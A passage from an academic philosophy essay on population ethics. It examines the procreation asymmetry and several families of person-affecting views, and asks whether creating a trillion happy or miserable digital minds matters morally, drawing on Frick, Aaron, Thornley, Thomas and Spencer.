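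In *Better to be than not to be?*, Arrhenius and Rabinowicz resist Broome in another way, by analyzing the better thing as the one it is fitting to prefer. They agree that nothing would have been worse for a person if she had never existed, but they deny that comparing her life with nonexistence implies otherwise.

A different argument for step 3 avoids Broome's problem. Its premises are that one world is better for someone than another exactly when their welfare is higher in it, and that nobody has any welfare, not even zero, in a world where they do not exist, just as a village without a river does not have a river of zero depth. Digital Added and Digital Better can still be compared, because the minds exist in both. Greaves and Cusbert answer that the argument begs the question. People who think existence can be better for someone already hold that an absent person can count as having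 zero welfare, or that the link between "better for" and higher welfare fails when one of the options is nonexistence. The reply is fair, but it gives supporters of step 3 no reason to change their minds either. Greaves and Cusbert conclude only that it is coherent to say that existing is better for someone, and leave open whether it is true.

### What happens to the miserable lives

Even if step 3 is true, the defence has a serious problem. Broome's reasoning also implies that a wretched life at −50 cannot be worse for a digital mind than never existing. If it were worse, never existing would have been better for the mind, but then there would have been no mind for it to be better for.

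Digital with Misery adds a million wretched minds to Digital Added and changes nothing else. Leaving them out is not better for the humans or the thriving minds, because their welfare is the same in both futures. It is not better for the wretched minds either, by the mirror image of step 3. By the person-affecting restriction, Digital Added is therefore no better than Digital with Misery. So the argument that there is no reason to create thriving minds also implies that there is no reason to avoid creating wretched ones. This contradicts the half of the procreative asymmetry that hardly anyone doubts.

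The restriction also gives strange results when we choose which minds to create. Suppose a company could build a trillion minds at welfare level 80 or a trillion entirely different minds at level 1. No mind exists in both futures, so neither future is better for any of them, and the restriction implies that the first is no better than the second. Derek Parfit called this difficulty the non-identity problem. Developers could face it frequently if changing a design often means creating a different mind.

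Someone might respond that a miserable life can be bad for the one who lives it without being worse than anything. Frick takes this idea from Jeff McMahan, who holds that a life is good for a person if the good things in it more than make up for the bad. This restores the complaint against creating the miserable minds. But then the lives of the thriving minds are good for them in the same sense, and we need to explain why this gives us no reason to create them. Frick calls this the objection from symmetry. He adds an objection from benefit, that if we have reason to give existing people more good years, we should also have reason to give good years to new people. He thinks any adequate defence of the asymmetry must answer both objections.

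### The golden rule

Some opponents of neutrality think these puzzles distract from something more obvious. In one thought experiment, a machine can create a particular person and show its operator that person's whole life in advance. Using it takes a few tedious hours, which the operator would rather spend on a walk. He looks at your life, with its friendships and disappointments, sees how much it would mean to you, and gives up the walk to create you. If you found out, you might well feel that he had done something enormously important for you, and thank him as you would someone who had saved your life.

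Now you are at the machine, and the life on the screen belongs to a stranger who would love it as much as you love yours. The golden rule is to treat others as we would want them to treat us. If you would want the operator to create you, you seem to have some reason to create the stranger. This reason concerns what the life would mean to him and does not treat him as a container for extra welfare. It need not be a duty, so declining to create him need not wrong anyone.

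People who feel little pull toward creating strangers may be comparing it with helping people who already exist, which feels much more pressing. That would explain the neutrality intuition without showing that it is true. Frick mentions a weaker asymmetry, on which we have reasons to create good lives, but much weaker ones than our reasons to help existing people. With a trillion minds, even weak reasons could be decisive. In Digital at a Cost, if we give a point of new welfare only a thousandth of the weight of a point for an existing human, the new minds' welfare still counts for 90 billion points, against the humans' loss of 10 billion.

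A defender of neutrality can accept that you would be grateful to the operator for creating you and still deny that the operator had a reason to do it. *A Less Bad Theory of the Procreation Asymmetry and the Non-Identity Problem* (Aaron 2023) describes theories on which morality tells us to avoid giving people grounds for complaint but not to give them grounds for gratitude. A miserable person could complain that we created her, but if we don't create a happy person, there is nobody to complain. In most cases where we apply the golden rule, such as helping a drowning stranger, the person would be grateful if we helped and could complain if we didn't, so our intuitions about those cases don't show whether gratitude or complaint matters. In the machine case, you would be grateful if you were created, but nobody could complain if you weren't, and people disagree about what to conclude from this.

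In one way, the test suits digital minds better than children. Parents usually decide to have a child, not to have the particular child they get. A developer with a detailed specification might know much more than parents do about which mind the project will produce and how its life will go, so the developer's position is closer to the operator's.

But a developer can also choose what the mind will care about. Suppose two digital minds would each have a life at 80. One would treasure its existence and be grateful to its makers, while the other would enjoy its life just as much but not care that it might never have existed. The golden rule seems to favour creating the grateful one, although the two lives are equally good. If gratitude were the source of the reason to create a mind, developers could make that reason as strong as they liked by making their products more grateful. Any reason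 must instead come from how good the life is for the mind, and according to neutrality, that gives no reason to create it. We may also find it hard to imagine the life of a mind that never had a body or a childhood, so the golden rule test could feel weaker for digital minds even if their lives are as good as ours.

### Reasons that wait for someone to exist

Frick thinks most views in this debate focus on whose welfare matters when they should focus on how it matters. In *Conditional reasons and the procreation asymmetry* (2020), the journal version of his argument, he traces the problem to the idea that we should "promote" welfare, meaning bring about as much of it as we can. If that is right, making an existing person happier and creating a happy person are both ways of promoting welfare.

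He argues that we do not treat other values this way. We have strong reasons to treat one another justly, but it would be absurd to create more people so that there could be more just treatment. We also don't make promises just to keep them. If I have promised to walk your dog, I have a reason to walk it, and if I know that I can't, I have a reason not to promise. But being able to keep the promise gives me no reason to make it.

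Frick finds the same pattern in practical needs. Anyone who climbs Everest needs a working oxygen mask. Not having one is a good reason to stay at home, but having one is not a reason to climb. In his terms, climbing subjects us to a standard that would not otherwise apply. We have reason to avoid becoming subject to a standard we will fail, but no reason to become subject to one just because we can meet it. Creating someone subjects us to the standard of giving them a life worth living.

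Frick gives a separate argument that we have no reason to create people just because they would be happy. He says people's happiness matters only because the people themselves matter. They matter because they have moral status, which depends on their characteristics, and people who never exist have no characteristics. So if a possible person never exists, her lack of happiness is of no moral concern. Frick concludes that we had no reason to create her, since ignoring a reason is always of some concern.

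He then states our reason as a conditional:

I have a moral reason to ensure that (if I create someone, they have a life worth living).

The brackets matter because they place the whole conditional inside the reason. In this "wide-scope" version, which is Frick's, the reason applies from the start and there are different ways to comply with it. Without the brackets, we might read the principle as "if I create a new person, I have a reason to make their life worth living". I would then have the reason only once I had created the person, so it could not count against creating someone whose life is bound to be miserable. Afterwards, it might be a reason to do something impossible.

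| What the developer does | "If I create a mind, its life is worth living" |
|---|---|
| Builds a mind that has a good life | True |
| Builds a mind that has a bad life | False |
| Builds no mind | True |

To get advice about particular choices, Frick needs rules for deriving ordinary reasons from this conditional one. The rules have to be narrow. If I have reason to (buy poison if I mean to poison someone), it had better not follow that I have reason to buy poison as soon as I form the plan, because I can still drop the plan. Frick adapts two rules from the philosopher Patricia Greenspan that apply only when part of the conditional is beyond our power to change:

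- If it is now unalterable that I create the person, I have a reason to make their life worth living.
- If it is unalterable that I will fail to make their life worth living, I have a reason not to create them.

Suppose a developer could build a contented system with welfare of 80 but decides not to. The conditional is still true, so the developer has not ignored any reason that comes from the system's welfare. If the only system the developer could build would have welfare of −50 whatever anyone did, the second rule gives a reason not to build it. Once a system exists, the developer has a reason to make its life worth living and can no longer comply by not building it. Both halves of the procreative asymmetry therefore follow from one principle.

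However, Aaron (2022) points out in *The Procreation Asymmetry Destabilized* that these rules cover unalterable failures but not merely foreseeable ones. A developer might be able to give a system a good life yet be certain to neglect it, because looking after it costs money. Building and then neglecting the system would still violate Frick's principle, but the second rule gives no separate reason not to build it. Defenders of Frick's view could extend the rule to foreseeable failures, and would probably want to, since neglect may be one of the main dangers for digital minds.

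Frick's view covers value as well as duty. In the second chapter of his thesis, he explains the goodness of outcomes in terms of our reasons for bringing them about, and concludes that adding a happy life does not in itself make the world better. On his view, the new minds' welfare gives us no reason to prefer Digital Added to Humans Only. In Digital at a Cost, the humans' loss is a reason against creating the new minds, and the minds' happiness does not cancel it, whereas it would if neutrality were greedy.

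### Does the explanation assume the asymmetry?

Bykvist and Campbell (2025), in *Frick's Defence of the Procreation Asymmetry*, find Frick's account more plausible than earlier ones but do not think it explains the asymmetry. They argue that the account relies on a further, unexplained asymmetry that in effect restates the original one, and that the wide-scope principle does not help.

Frick anticipated part of this. He admits that standards are themselves asymmetrical, since they give us reasons to avoid failing them but none to come under them and succeed. He says it would beg the question to use this to show that happy lives give no reason for creating them. But he relies on the argument about moral status for that, and uses standards only to unify the two halves of the asymmetry. His defence therefore depends heavily on the moral status argument.

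Critics have applied that argument's reasoning to misery. In a world where a possible person never exists, she has no moral status, so her lack of misery is of no moral concern either. If this reasoning shows that we have no reason to create happy people, it also shows that we have no reason to avoid creating miserable people. Frick can answer that a miserable person would exist in the world where she suffers, and that her moral status there gives us a reason not to bring that world about. But a happy person would also have moral status in the world where she flourishes, so moral status does not explain why suffering should count against a world when happiness does not count in favour of one.

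Frick also objects that utilitarianism treats people as interchangeable containers for welfare. Even if that is true, someone could believe that each person's welfare matters for that person's own sake and still see a reason to create more people. Frick discusses a principle of this kind, on which we have reason to create happy people because it benefits them, and concedes that it avoids some of utilitarianism's problems. He rejects it because he thinks reasons to benefit people depend on their existence, which is a return to the argument about moral status.

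Aaron doubts that the comparison with promises succeeds in making that dependence seem familiar. Suppose you are going to bring a friend some cookies. Promising beforehand to bring them usually makes things no better, even if you keep the promise, though breaking it would be bad. Someone who thinks we should promote the good can therefore explain why we don't go around making promises. But a happy life contains something good for the person who lives it.

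In another of Aaron's examples, you could make someone who cannot scratch her own nose want you to scratch it, and then scratch it. There seems to be no reason to do this, although there is a reason not to create the desire and then leave her itching. But if learning an instrument would be good for a child, we have a reason to make the child want to learn. We seem to lack a reason to create a desire only when satisfying it adds nothing good.

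Aaron makes similar points about justice. Perhaps just treatment is the absence of something bad, in which case creating people to treat one another justly adds no value. Perhaps it is good only because it makes lives go better, in which case the example repeats the claim about happy lives. Or perhaps even existing people have no reason of justice to start cooperating with strangers, only a reason to be fair if they do. Then justice would not show the contrast between existing and new people that Frick needs.

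Some critics think the comparison with promises belittles human life. If keeping a promise is neutral and only breaking one matters, then treating people as morally similar to promises suggests that a human life has a possible downside but no upside. Frick would reject that description. He thinks people matter in themselves, unlike promises, and he has separate grounds for wanting humanity to survive. But he denies that the fact that someone would matter once they existed is a reason to create them.

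He might express this by saying that we can act for a friend's sake but cannot create someone for her own sake. Aaron replies that "for her sake" has a weak and a strong sense. In the weak sense, the reason only has to concern what would be good or bad for her, so we can create a happy person for her sake and avoid creating a miserable person for her sake. The strong sense requires that she already exist, so we can do neither.

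Frick's wide-scope principle is about how to treat a person if we create her, but that may not be enough to get around this. Aaron constructs a rival principle: we have a reason to make it false that (if we create someone, we do not make her happy). The only way to make that conditional false is to create someone and make her happy. If we accept both this principle and Frick's, we have reasons to create happy people and reasons not to create miserable ones.

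The rival principle is only a roundabout instruction to create happy people, as Frick's defenders could object. But Frick's own principle is equivalent to an instruction not to create people and then fail them. Both principles can be restated in this way, so Bykvist and Campbell seem to be right that a principle's form cannot show which reasons we have.

None of this shows that the asymmetry is false. Frick does not claim to have a conclusive argument against people who reject it, and thinks he does not need one because so many people find it plausible, including some who have argued against it. Aaron replies that the intuition is not universal, citing an experiment by the economist Dean Spears in which nearly three-quarters of participants said there are reasons to create people just because they would be happy. Aaron thinks confounding factors make that result invalid, so it is weak evidence.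 But Frick's argument gives people who don't already share the intuition little reason to accept the asymmetry.

### Choosing between better and worse lives

The principle about lives worth living does not favour Digital Better over Digital Added, because the minds have good lives in both. Frick's answer is that a standard can be met more or less fully. I can keep a promise to meet you at noon by arriving at five past, but I keep it more fully if I arrive on time. Similarly, a mind at 90 meets the standard more fully than a mind at 80. Frick holds that if we are going to create someone, we have a reason to choose the person for whom we can meet the standard more fully, even if we had no reason to create anyone. This would also explain why a company should build a trillion minds at 80 instead of a different trillion at 1.

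Frick's example is a choice between two job candidates who would both receive adequate pay, though high taxes would leave one with much less. Frick thinks we have a reason to hire the candidate who would take home more, even if the total good we do is the same. Aaron suspects that people who agree are reacting to the high taxes, and offers a case without them. One freelance designer would receive $4,000 and another $5,000, both clearly adequate. Each would buy the same computer, which costs $2,000 in the first designer's country and $3,000 in the second's, and everything else costs the same on average. Aaron finds that people do not think it matters which designer gets the job. When the good done is equal, the fact that one person would be paid "more adequately" seems to give us no reason to choose them.

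Digital minds raise another problem, because their designs could have very different limits. Suppose a simple design would reach its maximum welfare of 20, while a more complex one would reach 90 out of a possible 200. If we measure each mind against its own maximum, the simple mind meets its standard completely and the complex one gets less than halfway. This implies that we should build the simple one, which is hard to accept. Frick can avoid this conclusion by measuring every mind on the same scale of welfare, but it is then unclear in what sense the simple mind, which has all the welfare it could have, meets its own standard less fully. Preferring the complex mind begins to look like a preference for more welfare.

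### Preventing the bad without promoting the good

Aaron later defended the asymmetry himself in *A Less Bad Theory*, which argues that we have moral reasons to prevent what is bad for individuals but none to promote what is good for them. On this view, we have a reason not to create a wretched mind, because doing so brings something bad into the world, but no reason to create a thriving one, even though that brings something good.

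On its own, this view would be bleak for people who already exist, because it would give us no reason to make a contented person happier. Aaron therefore counts unfulfilled potential as one of the bad things. An accident that leaves a five-year-old able to enjoy only what a contented dog enjoys is a great misfortune for the child, even if the child never feels it as one, though a dog with the same pleasures suffers no such misfortune. We can therefore have a reason to make contented people happier, because doing so reduces how far their lives fall short of their potential.

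Aaron measures potential by the kind of being someone is, not by what that individual could have achieved. A boy born with an incurable condition may do as well as he could, but his life still falls far short of a good human life. This lets the theory handle choices between different people. Someone who lives happily but dies at thirty has more unfulfilled potential than a different person who lives happily to seventy, so there is a reason to create the second person rather than the first.

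It is much less clear what kind a digital mind belongs to. If the kind is "digital mind", and some digital minds are super-beneficiaries with welfare in the thousands, a mind with welfare of 80 is terribly unfortunate. If the kind is one particular model that never does better than 80, the same mind may have no unfulfilled potential at all. Aaron suggests giving less weight to levels that members of a kind are unlikely to reach, which helps avoid counting humans as unfortunate merely because they could in theory live happily for a million years. But how likely digital minds are to reach higher levels depends partly on their makers, so a company could make its minds count as less unfortunate by never building any that do better.

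Suppose we settle this by setting the potential of the minds in the test futures at 90. Digital Better then ranks above Digital Added, as it should. But every mind in Digital Added falls ten points short of its potential, and Humans Only contains no such misfortunes. If we have reasons to prevent the bad but none to promote the good, we seem to have a trillion reasons to prefer Humans Only. We would then be opposed to creating thriving minds rather than neutral about it. Ordinary good lives raise the same problem because they also contain some pain. For the theory to remain neutral, the good in a life would have to cancel the bad without becoming a reason to create that life.

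## What different person-affecting views say about a large digital population

Frick and Aaron try to explain why the fact that a life would be good gives no reason to create it. A developer deciding whether to build a trillion minds also has to consider that the project might make existing humans worse off, or that a few of the minds might be miserable. Person-affecting views differ on these cases because they differ on whose lives are extra and what a good extra life can make up for.

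The verdicts below are about what we may do, not about which future is better. EJT (2024) calls person-affecting views of this kind "deontic" in *My favourite arguments against person-affecting views*. Each verdict is for a choice between two futures, because adding a third option raises further problems.

### Who counts as extra

Thornley sorts person-affecting views into five families.

| Family | Who is extra | Are the trillion minds extra in a choice between Humans Only and Digital Added? | And between Digital Added and Digital Better? |
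|---|---|---|---|
| Presentism | People who do not exist yet | Yes | Yes |
| Actualism | People who never in fact exist | Only if we choose Humans Only | No |
| Necessitarianism | People whose existence depends on our choice | Yes | No |
| Comparativism | People who exist in only one of the two futures compared | Yes | No |
| Harm-minimisation | People who exist in one future but not the other | Yes | No |

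On harm-minimisation views, we should choose the future with the least harm. A person is harmed to the extent that their welfare is lower than it could have been, and nobody can be harmed in a future where they don't exist. If the choice is between Humans Only and Digital Added, neither contains harm, so we may choose either. If the choice is between Digital Added and Digital Better, Digital Added does contain harm, because each digital mind has ten points less welfare than it could have had.

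Presentism is the only family that gives us no reason to prefer Digital Better to Digital Added. The minds will exist either way, but they don't exist yet, so their extra ten points don't count. It treats human children not yet born the same way. Shulman and Bostrom note that a strict view of this kind gives us no moral reason to protect future generations from climate change, and they expect most people to reject it for such reasons.

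Necessitarianism and comparativism agree whenever there are only two options. Many published views don't fit neatly into one family. Thornley finds that Narveson's 1973 view seems largely actualist, while other views are presentist in some passages and necessitarian in others.

### What a good new life can justify

Each family of views has symmetric and asymmetric versions, which differ in how they treat extra people whose lives are bad. Symmetric versions give no weight to the welfare of extra people, while asymmetric versions count bad extra lives as much as anyone else's, but not good ones.

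Asymmetric views differ on what good new lives can justify. Thomas (2019), in *The Asymmetry, Uncertainty, and the Long Term*, distinguishes two cases. In "mixed addition", some of the new lives are good and others are bad. In costly addition, all the new lives are good but existing people lose something. A soft view permits both if the good lives are good enough. A hard view permits mixed addition but not costly addition. A very hard view forbids both, however good the good lives are.

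The table shows the verdicts when the alternative is Humans Only. "Permitted" means we may choose either future, and "forbidden" means we must choose Humans Only. Actualist views can imply other verdicts, as explained below.

| Future | Soft | Hard | Very hard | Total utilitarianism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Added | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted | Required |
| Digital at a Cost | Permitted | Forbidden | Forbidden | Required |
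| Digital with Misery | Permitted | Permitted | Forbidden | Required |

All three asymmetric views permit Digital Added because nobody has a bad life in it and no human loses anything. None of them would require it even if each mind had a welfare of 9,000 instead of 80.

In Digital at a Cost, each human loses one point. On a hard view, no number of thriving minds can justify that loss, or even a much smaller one. Thornley describes a case where there will be no future generations unless one person endures the small pain of scratching a finger. If we consider only welfare, hard views imply that enduring the scratch is wrong, no matter how many wonderful lives depend on it.

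A soft view needs an explanation of how good lives can justify a loss without creating a duty. Thornley's *The Procreation Asymmetry, Improvable-Life Avoidance, and Impairable-Life Acceptance* describes a theory by Abelard Podgorski that provides one using complaints and answers. In Digital at a Cost, each human has a complaint of strength 1, for a total of 10 billion. Each digital mind has a good life that it would otherwise have lacked, which provides an answer as strong as its welfare, for a total of 90 trillion. The answers outweigh the complaints, so nobody has an unanswered complaint against Digital at a Cost. Nobody has a complaint against Humans Only either, because minds that never exist cannot have complaints. We may therefore choose either future. The remaining 89.99 trillion points of answers have no effect, because answers can only reduce complaints to zero.

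Greediness reappears here, because the minds' welfare can make it permissible to create them even when doing so severely harms humans. If every human fell from 80 to −100, the minds' total welfare of 90 trillion would more than offset the humans' total loss of 1.8 trillion. A soft view can avoid this by adding rights that no amount of welfare can override, but the limit on harm then comes from those rights.

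Digital with Misery contains a million minds with welfare of −50 each, so their complaints total 50 million. Soft and hard views permit it because the thriving minds have 80 trillion points of welfare. Very hard views forbid it. Simple harm-minimisation views that treat never existing as zero welfare also forbid it, because on these views Digital with Misery involves 50 million points of harm and Humans Only involves none.

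Hard views fall awkwardly between the other two. They allow the thriving minds' happiness to justify creating someone whose whole life is wretched, but not taking one point from someone at 80. Thomas suggests that if good lives can justify creating a wretched one, perhaps they should also justify some loss to the current generation. But he also thinks "wide" hard views (explained below) are probably the most popular kind.

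Symmetric views outside the actualist family give the same three verdicts as hard views, but their reason for permitting Digital with Misery is much less attractive. They permit it because the wretched lives don't count, and they would still permit it if the thriving minds were left out. In one of Thornley's examples, someone makes existing people slightly worse off to prevent a huge number of awful lives, which seems right but is wrong on a symmetric view. An asymmetric view that adds up welfare would let us lower each of the 10 billion humans' welfare by up to 0.005 points to prevent the million wretched lives, while a symmetric view wouldn't let us lower it at all.

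### When the verdict depends on what we do

Actualists give weight to the people who actually exist, now or later, and our choice can affect who those people are. In *The Procreative Asymmetry and the Impossibility of Elusive Permission*, Spencer examines strong actualism, a version that judges every option by how good it is for actual people. It also assumes that a happy life is better for the person who lives it than never existing, which many defenders of neutrality deny.

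If we choose Humans Only, the digital minds never exist, and the two futures are equally good for everyone who does exist, so we were permitted to choose either. If we choose Digital Added, a trillion actual minds are better off than if they had never existed, and nobody is worse off, so we were required to create them. We can't violate this requirement, because it applies only if we create the minds.

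With Digital at a Cost, the result is stranger still, because whichever option we choose turns out to have been required. If we choose Humans Only, only the humans are actual, and they would each have lost a point under Digital at a Cost, so Humans Only was required. If we choose Digital at a Cost, the digital minds are actual too. When we add up everyone's welfare, their gain is far greater than the humans' loss, so Digital at a Cost was required.

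This pattern is much harder to accept for bad lives. Suppose we could create a million minds at −50 and nobody else. If we create them, we act wrongly. But if we don't, there are no actual victims, so strong actualism implies that creating them would have been permissible. Spencer calls this an "elusive" permission, since we would lose it by using it. If a company had to build one of two equally miserable groups of minds, strong actualism would imply that it should have built the other group, whichever one it chose.

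Weak actualism avoids this by judging each option by how good it is for the people who would exist if we chose it. Creating the wretched minds is then wrong whether or not we do it. If we add up welfare, weak actualism also gives all the verdicts in the soft column. Digital at a Cost and Humans Only are each the best option for those who would exist if we chose it, so both are permitted.

Spencer prefers a third version, stable actualism, which requires an option to be best both for the people who actually exist and for the people who would exist if we chose it. Spencer argues that a fact can make an option permissible only if it would still be a fact if we took that option, and thinks the same is true of beliefs. The evidence might suggest that I would be a good politician, but I shouldn't believe it if believing it would be strong evidence that I wouldn't be.

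Stable actualism rules out creating the wretched minds, but it still implies that Digital Added is required only if we choose it. Spencer defends this by arguing that if we create happy people, we should afterwards be glad we did, but if we don't, we need not regret it. Broome finds it "quite implausible that what one ought to do depends on what one does". The theory also gives the developer little guidance here, because it implies that building the minds was required once they have been built, but not that a developer who is still deciding should build them.

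### Which minds to build

Often the choice is which minds to create, rather than whether to create any. On a narrow view, only the very same individual can count as existing in both futures. If a company can build a trillion minds at welfare level 80 or a different trillion at level 1, no mind exists in both futures, so the company may build either group. A wide view requires the company to build the better-off group. It first matches people who exist in both futures with themselves, then pairs the remaining people in one future with those in the other, and treats each pair as one person who could be better or worse off. Meacham's *Person-Affecting Views and Saturating Counterpart Relations* combines this kind of pairing with harm-minimisation, and pairs as many people as possible.

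This makes no difference to the verdict table, because Humans Only contains no one to pair with the digital minds. But a real future without digital minds would contain later generations of humans. Suppose 90 billion people at welfare level 80 will be born over the next few centuries unless 90 billion digital minds at level 90 take their place, with no effect on existing people. On a narrow view, we may choose either future. A wide view pairs each digital mind with one of the future humans and requires us to create the minds. So a view can be neutral about adding happy digital minds to humanity and still require us to replace future humans with them.

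Narrow views face the non-identity problem. If creating digital minds changes which humans are born later, none of those humans can be worse off as a result, because they would not otherwise have existed. Shulman and Bostrom observe that a person-affecting principle would then presumably give us no duty to avoid creating super-beneficiaries, even if future humans had much worse lives than the people who would have been born in their place.

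### Existing people first

Person-affecting views are attractive partly because they put existing people before possible ones. Thornley's version of this idea, which other philosophers call the Deeper Intuition, is that we ought to give an existing person a benefit of a certain size rather than create a new person with exactly that much welfare. So if the same resources could either add 80 points of welfare to a human's life or create a digital mind with 80 points, we should help the human. Hard and very hard views go further and require us to help the human even if we could instead create a trillion such minds. Soft views may permit us to create the minds, but they never require it.

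Thornley illustrates the stakes by comparing two donations of $4,500. One would save a child from malaria and give them about 70 more years of good life. The other would raise the chance that humanity survives the century by one in ten quadrillion. If survival would lead to a hundred quadrillion good lives of 70 years each, the second donation's expected gain is ten lives, or 700 years, which is ten times the expected total welfare gained by saving the child. Person-affecting views let us save the child, because the child already exists and nearly all of the others may never exist.

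This priority applies to everyone who exists, whether or not they are human. Once the trillion minds in Digital Added are running, they are existing people too. Taking one point from each human would then let us give ten points to each mind, a gain a thousand times as large as the loss, and the result would be Digital at a Cost. If a hard view adds up the welfare of existing people and requires us to do what is best, it forbids creating the minds when each human would lose a point, but requires us to take that point once the minds exist. A defender who foresees this should count the later loss to humans as a reason against creating the minds. Shulman and Bostrom cite a related argument from Nicholas Agar, who opposes creating beings with much greater potential for wellbeing partly because we might then have to give up our resources to them.

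Copying makes it less clear who already exists. Thornley imagines a woman called Anna, whose life will contain 80 points of welfare if we leave her alone. If we instead split her brain between two new bodies, she would have 70 points before the split, and each of the two resulting people would have 100 after it. If both count as additional people, a hard view forbids the split. But everything that matters in Anna's survival seems to continue in each of them, so the split seems good for her. If neither counts as an additional person, their welfare counts in full, and a view that adds up welfare can require us to create more such people instead of helping those who are suffering now.

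Software can branch whenever someone copies it, which humans can do only in science fiction. A company with one happy digital mind could copy it a trillion times and argue that doing so benefits a mind that already exists. If the company is right, giving priority to existing people no longer limits the size of the digital population, and most views that add up welfare would favour making the copies. Defenders of person-affecting views who reject this argument have to explain why a copy that continues the original's thoughts and memories counts for less than the original.

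### When good lives are not guaranteed

In the five futures, we know in advance how every life will go. A real developer would be taking a risk. Suppose each of a trillion minds will probably have a life at 80 but has a one-in-a-million chance of a life at −50. The expected number of bad lives is 10¹² × 10⁻⁶, or one million. If the risks are independent, the chance that no life is bad is

(1 − 10⁻⁶)^(10¹²) ≈ e^(−1,000,000)

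This number has more than 434,000 zeros after the decimal point before any other digit. A developer who sets out to create Digital Added should therefore expect a result very like Digital with Misery, which a very hard view forbids even though it permits Digital Added. Even to bring the expected number of bad lives down to one, the developer would have to reduce each mind's risk of a bad life to one in a trillion.

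But the risks might not be independent. If the minds are copies that share a design, one flaw could ruin all of them. There might then be a one-in-a-million chance that all of them have bad lives, and otherwise none would. The expected number of bad lives is still a million, but it is much less obvious that a very hard view should forbid the project. Thornley describes how to extend person-affecting views to risk as an open question.

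Thomas proposes three principles. First, rearranging which people's good and bad luck occur together doesn't change what we should do, as long as each person's prospects under each option stay the same. Second, in any given state of the world, only the number of individuals who receive each outcome matters, not their identities. Third, multiplying the number of people affected, while keeping the same pattern of interests, doesn't change what we should do.

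We can apply these principles to the shared flaw by dividing the possibilities into a million equally likely states, with all trillion minds wretched in just one of them. Thomas's principle about individual prospects lets us change the gamble so that a different million minds are wretched in each state. The principle about individuals then lets us swap the minds so that the same million are wretched in every state. The outcome is now the same in every state, so we should treat the original gamble as if it were certain to produce a million wretched lives and nearly a trillion good ones, whether or not the risks are independent.

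The principle about multiplying people extends this to a single mind, because it implies that creating one mind with a one-in-a-million risk of a wretched life is equivalent to creating a million minds, one of which is certain to be wretched. A very hard view that includes all three principles therefore forbids creating even one such mind. It presumably forbids having children as well, since few parents could guarantee a lower risk.

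This comes close to antinatalism, which Roberts (2025), in *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition*, describes as the position that human extinction is better than survival. McMahan thinks only a few theorists hold that position. Nils Holtug argued that the procreative asymmetry leads to antinatalism, because future misery would count against continuing and future happiness would not count in favor of it. Mogensen, in *Do not go gentle*, replies that this does not follow if neutrality is greedy, and defenders of the asymmetry have independent reasons to think it is. Greediness is a problem when it hides harm to existing people, but here it lets the asymmetry avoid antinatalism. Very hard views reject the corresponding idea about permission, so Mogensen's reply doesn't help them.

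### How good lives can offset bad ones

In a small example from Thomas, Adam exists at level 10, and we could create Eve and Cain, also at 10, and Abel at −1. Abel would have a complaint, and nobody could complain if we created no one, so it seems we should create no one. Thomas doesn't find this compelling, and uses Joshua Gert's distinction between reasons that require an act and reasons that only justify it. The pleasure of a holiday can justify the expense, but nobody has to go on one. Similarly, Eve's and Cain's good lives might justify creating the group without requiring it. This is consistent with the procreative asymmetry if the asymmetry is only about requiring reasons, as in *A Portable Defense of the Procreation Asymmetry*.

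Thomas then gives a rule for a wide, hard view. To compare a larger population with a smaller one, add together:

- the change in total welfare for the people who exist in both futures;
- the difference in welfare between the people who exist only in the smaller population and an equal number of those who exist only in the larger one;
- the welfare of the remaining people in the larger population, but only if it is negative overall.

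When there is risk, the rule uses expected numbers and expected totals. In the trillion-mind project, no human gains or loses, and all the minds are surplus. Their expected total is positive, about 79.99987 trillion, so it counts as zero. The developer may go ahead but doesn't have to.

Under this rule, good lives can cancel bad ones, but they can never push the total above zero. Suppose a project would create a million minds at −50 and some minds at 80. With 600,000 minds at 80, the total is −2 million, so the project is forbidden. With 625,000, the total is zero and the project is permitted. Adding another billion minds at 80 would leave the total at zero. The good lives matter a great deal to someone who wants to go ahead for other reasons, such as the work the minds would do, because they can make the project permissible. But if the project is cancelled, the absence of those lives doesn't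 count as a loss.

Because the rule uses totals, it permits a lot of misery. If each mind had a 61% chance of a life at −50, the expected total would still be positive, so the rule would permit a project with about 610 billion minds living such lives. Someone who finds that unacceptable could give bad lives extra weight, though with enough weight the view would become very hard to satisfy in practice.

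Shulman and Bostrom cite Thomas for a more demanding idea, that we must keep the total welfare of the future above zero and may therefore need to create many super-beneficiaries to offset other beings' misery. Whether Thomas's rule supports this depends on whether the miserable beings would be the same individuals whatever we do. Suppose a million minds at −50 will exist either way. If they are the same individuals, their welfare cancels out of the comparison, and the rule gives us no reason to add thriving minds. But suppose that adding 625,000 minds at 80 would also change which million wretched minds exist. The 1,625,000 new minds would then average zero. Assuming the rule shares their total welfare equally among them, a million of them at zero compare favourably with the million at −50 who would otherwise have existed, so the rule requires us to add the thriving minds. Yet just as many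 minds would be wretched, and just as badly off, so it is hard to see why their identities should matter.

The case for making the minds safer doesn't depend on details of this kind. If the developer can cut the risk of a wretched life from one in a million to one in ten million, the expected number of such lives falls from a million to 100,000. The same minds exist either way, so most families of views don't count them as extra. Asymmetric presentists care about bad lives even when they count those minds as extra. Thomas concludes that a great many views would support reducing the number and severity of bad future lives.

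## Whether person-affecting views choose consistently

Every verdict so far concerns a choice between two futures. Developers will usually have more than two options, and adding an option can change which minds count as extra people.

If the only options are Digital Added and Digital Better, a necessitarian would require Digital Better, because the digital minds would exist either way and their additional ten points would get full weight. If Humans Only is added as a third option, the minds' existence depends on our choice, and their good lives no longer count. We may then choose Digital Added, even though Digital Better would give a trillion minds ten more points each without making anyone worse off.

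Harm-minimisation does better here. Under this view, each mind suffers ten points of harm in Digital Added and there is no harm in the other two futures, so the view rules out only Digital Added. Comparativism gives no verdict as it stands, because it compares futures in pairs. Thornley notes that its supporters usually add a rule for cases with three or more options.

Harm-minimisation therefore permits choosing Digital Added over Humans Only, but not if Digital Better is also available. Philosophers call such a verdict menu-dependent. This example is easy to accept because the new option is a better version of the one it rules out, but others are much harder.

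### Amy, Bobby, or both

On a narrow view, which never treats one person as a substitute for another, we may create either Amy, with a barely good life at welfare level 1, or Bobby, with a wonderful life at 100. *Papers in Population Ethics* (Thornley 2023) adds the option of creating both with mediocre lives. The thesis sets both lives at 2, but the table uses 10, as Thornley later did. The last two columns show the harm that a harm-minimisation view would count.

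| Option | Amy's welfare | Bobby's welfare | Harm to Amy | Harm to Bobby |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amy alone | 1 | does not exist | 9 | 0 |
| Bobby alone | does not exist | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Both | 10 | 10 | 0 | 90 |

A narrow view has to permit at least one of these options, and Thornley argues that it gets into trouble whichever it permits.

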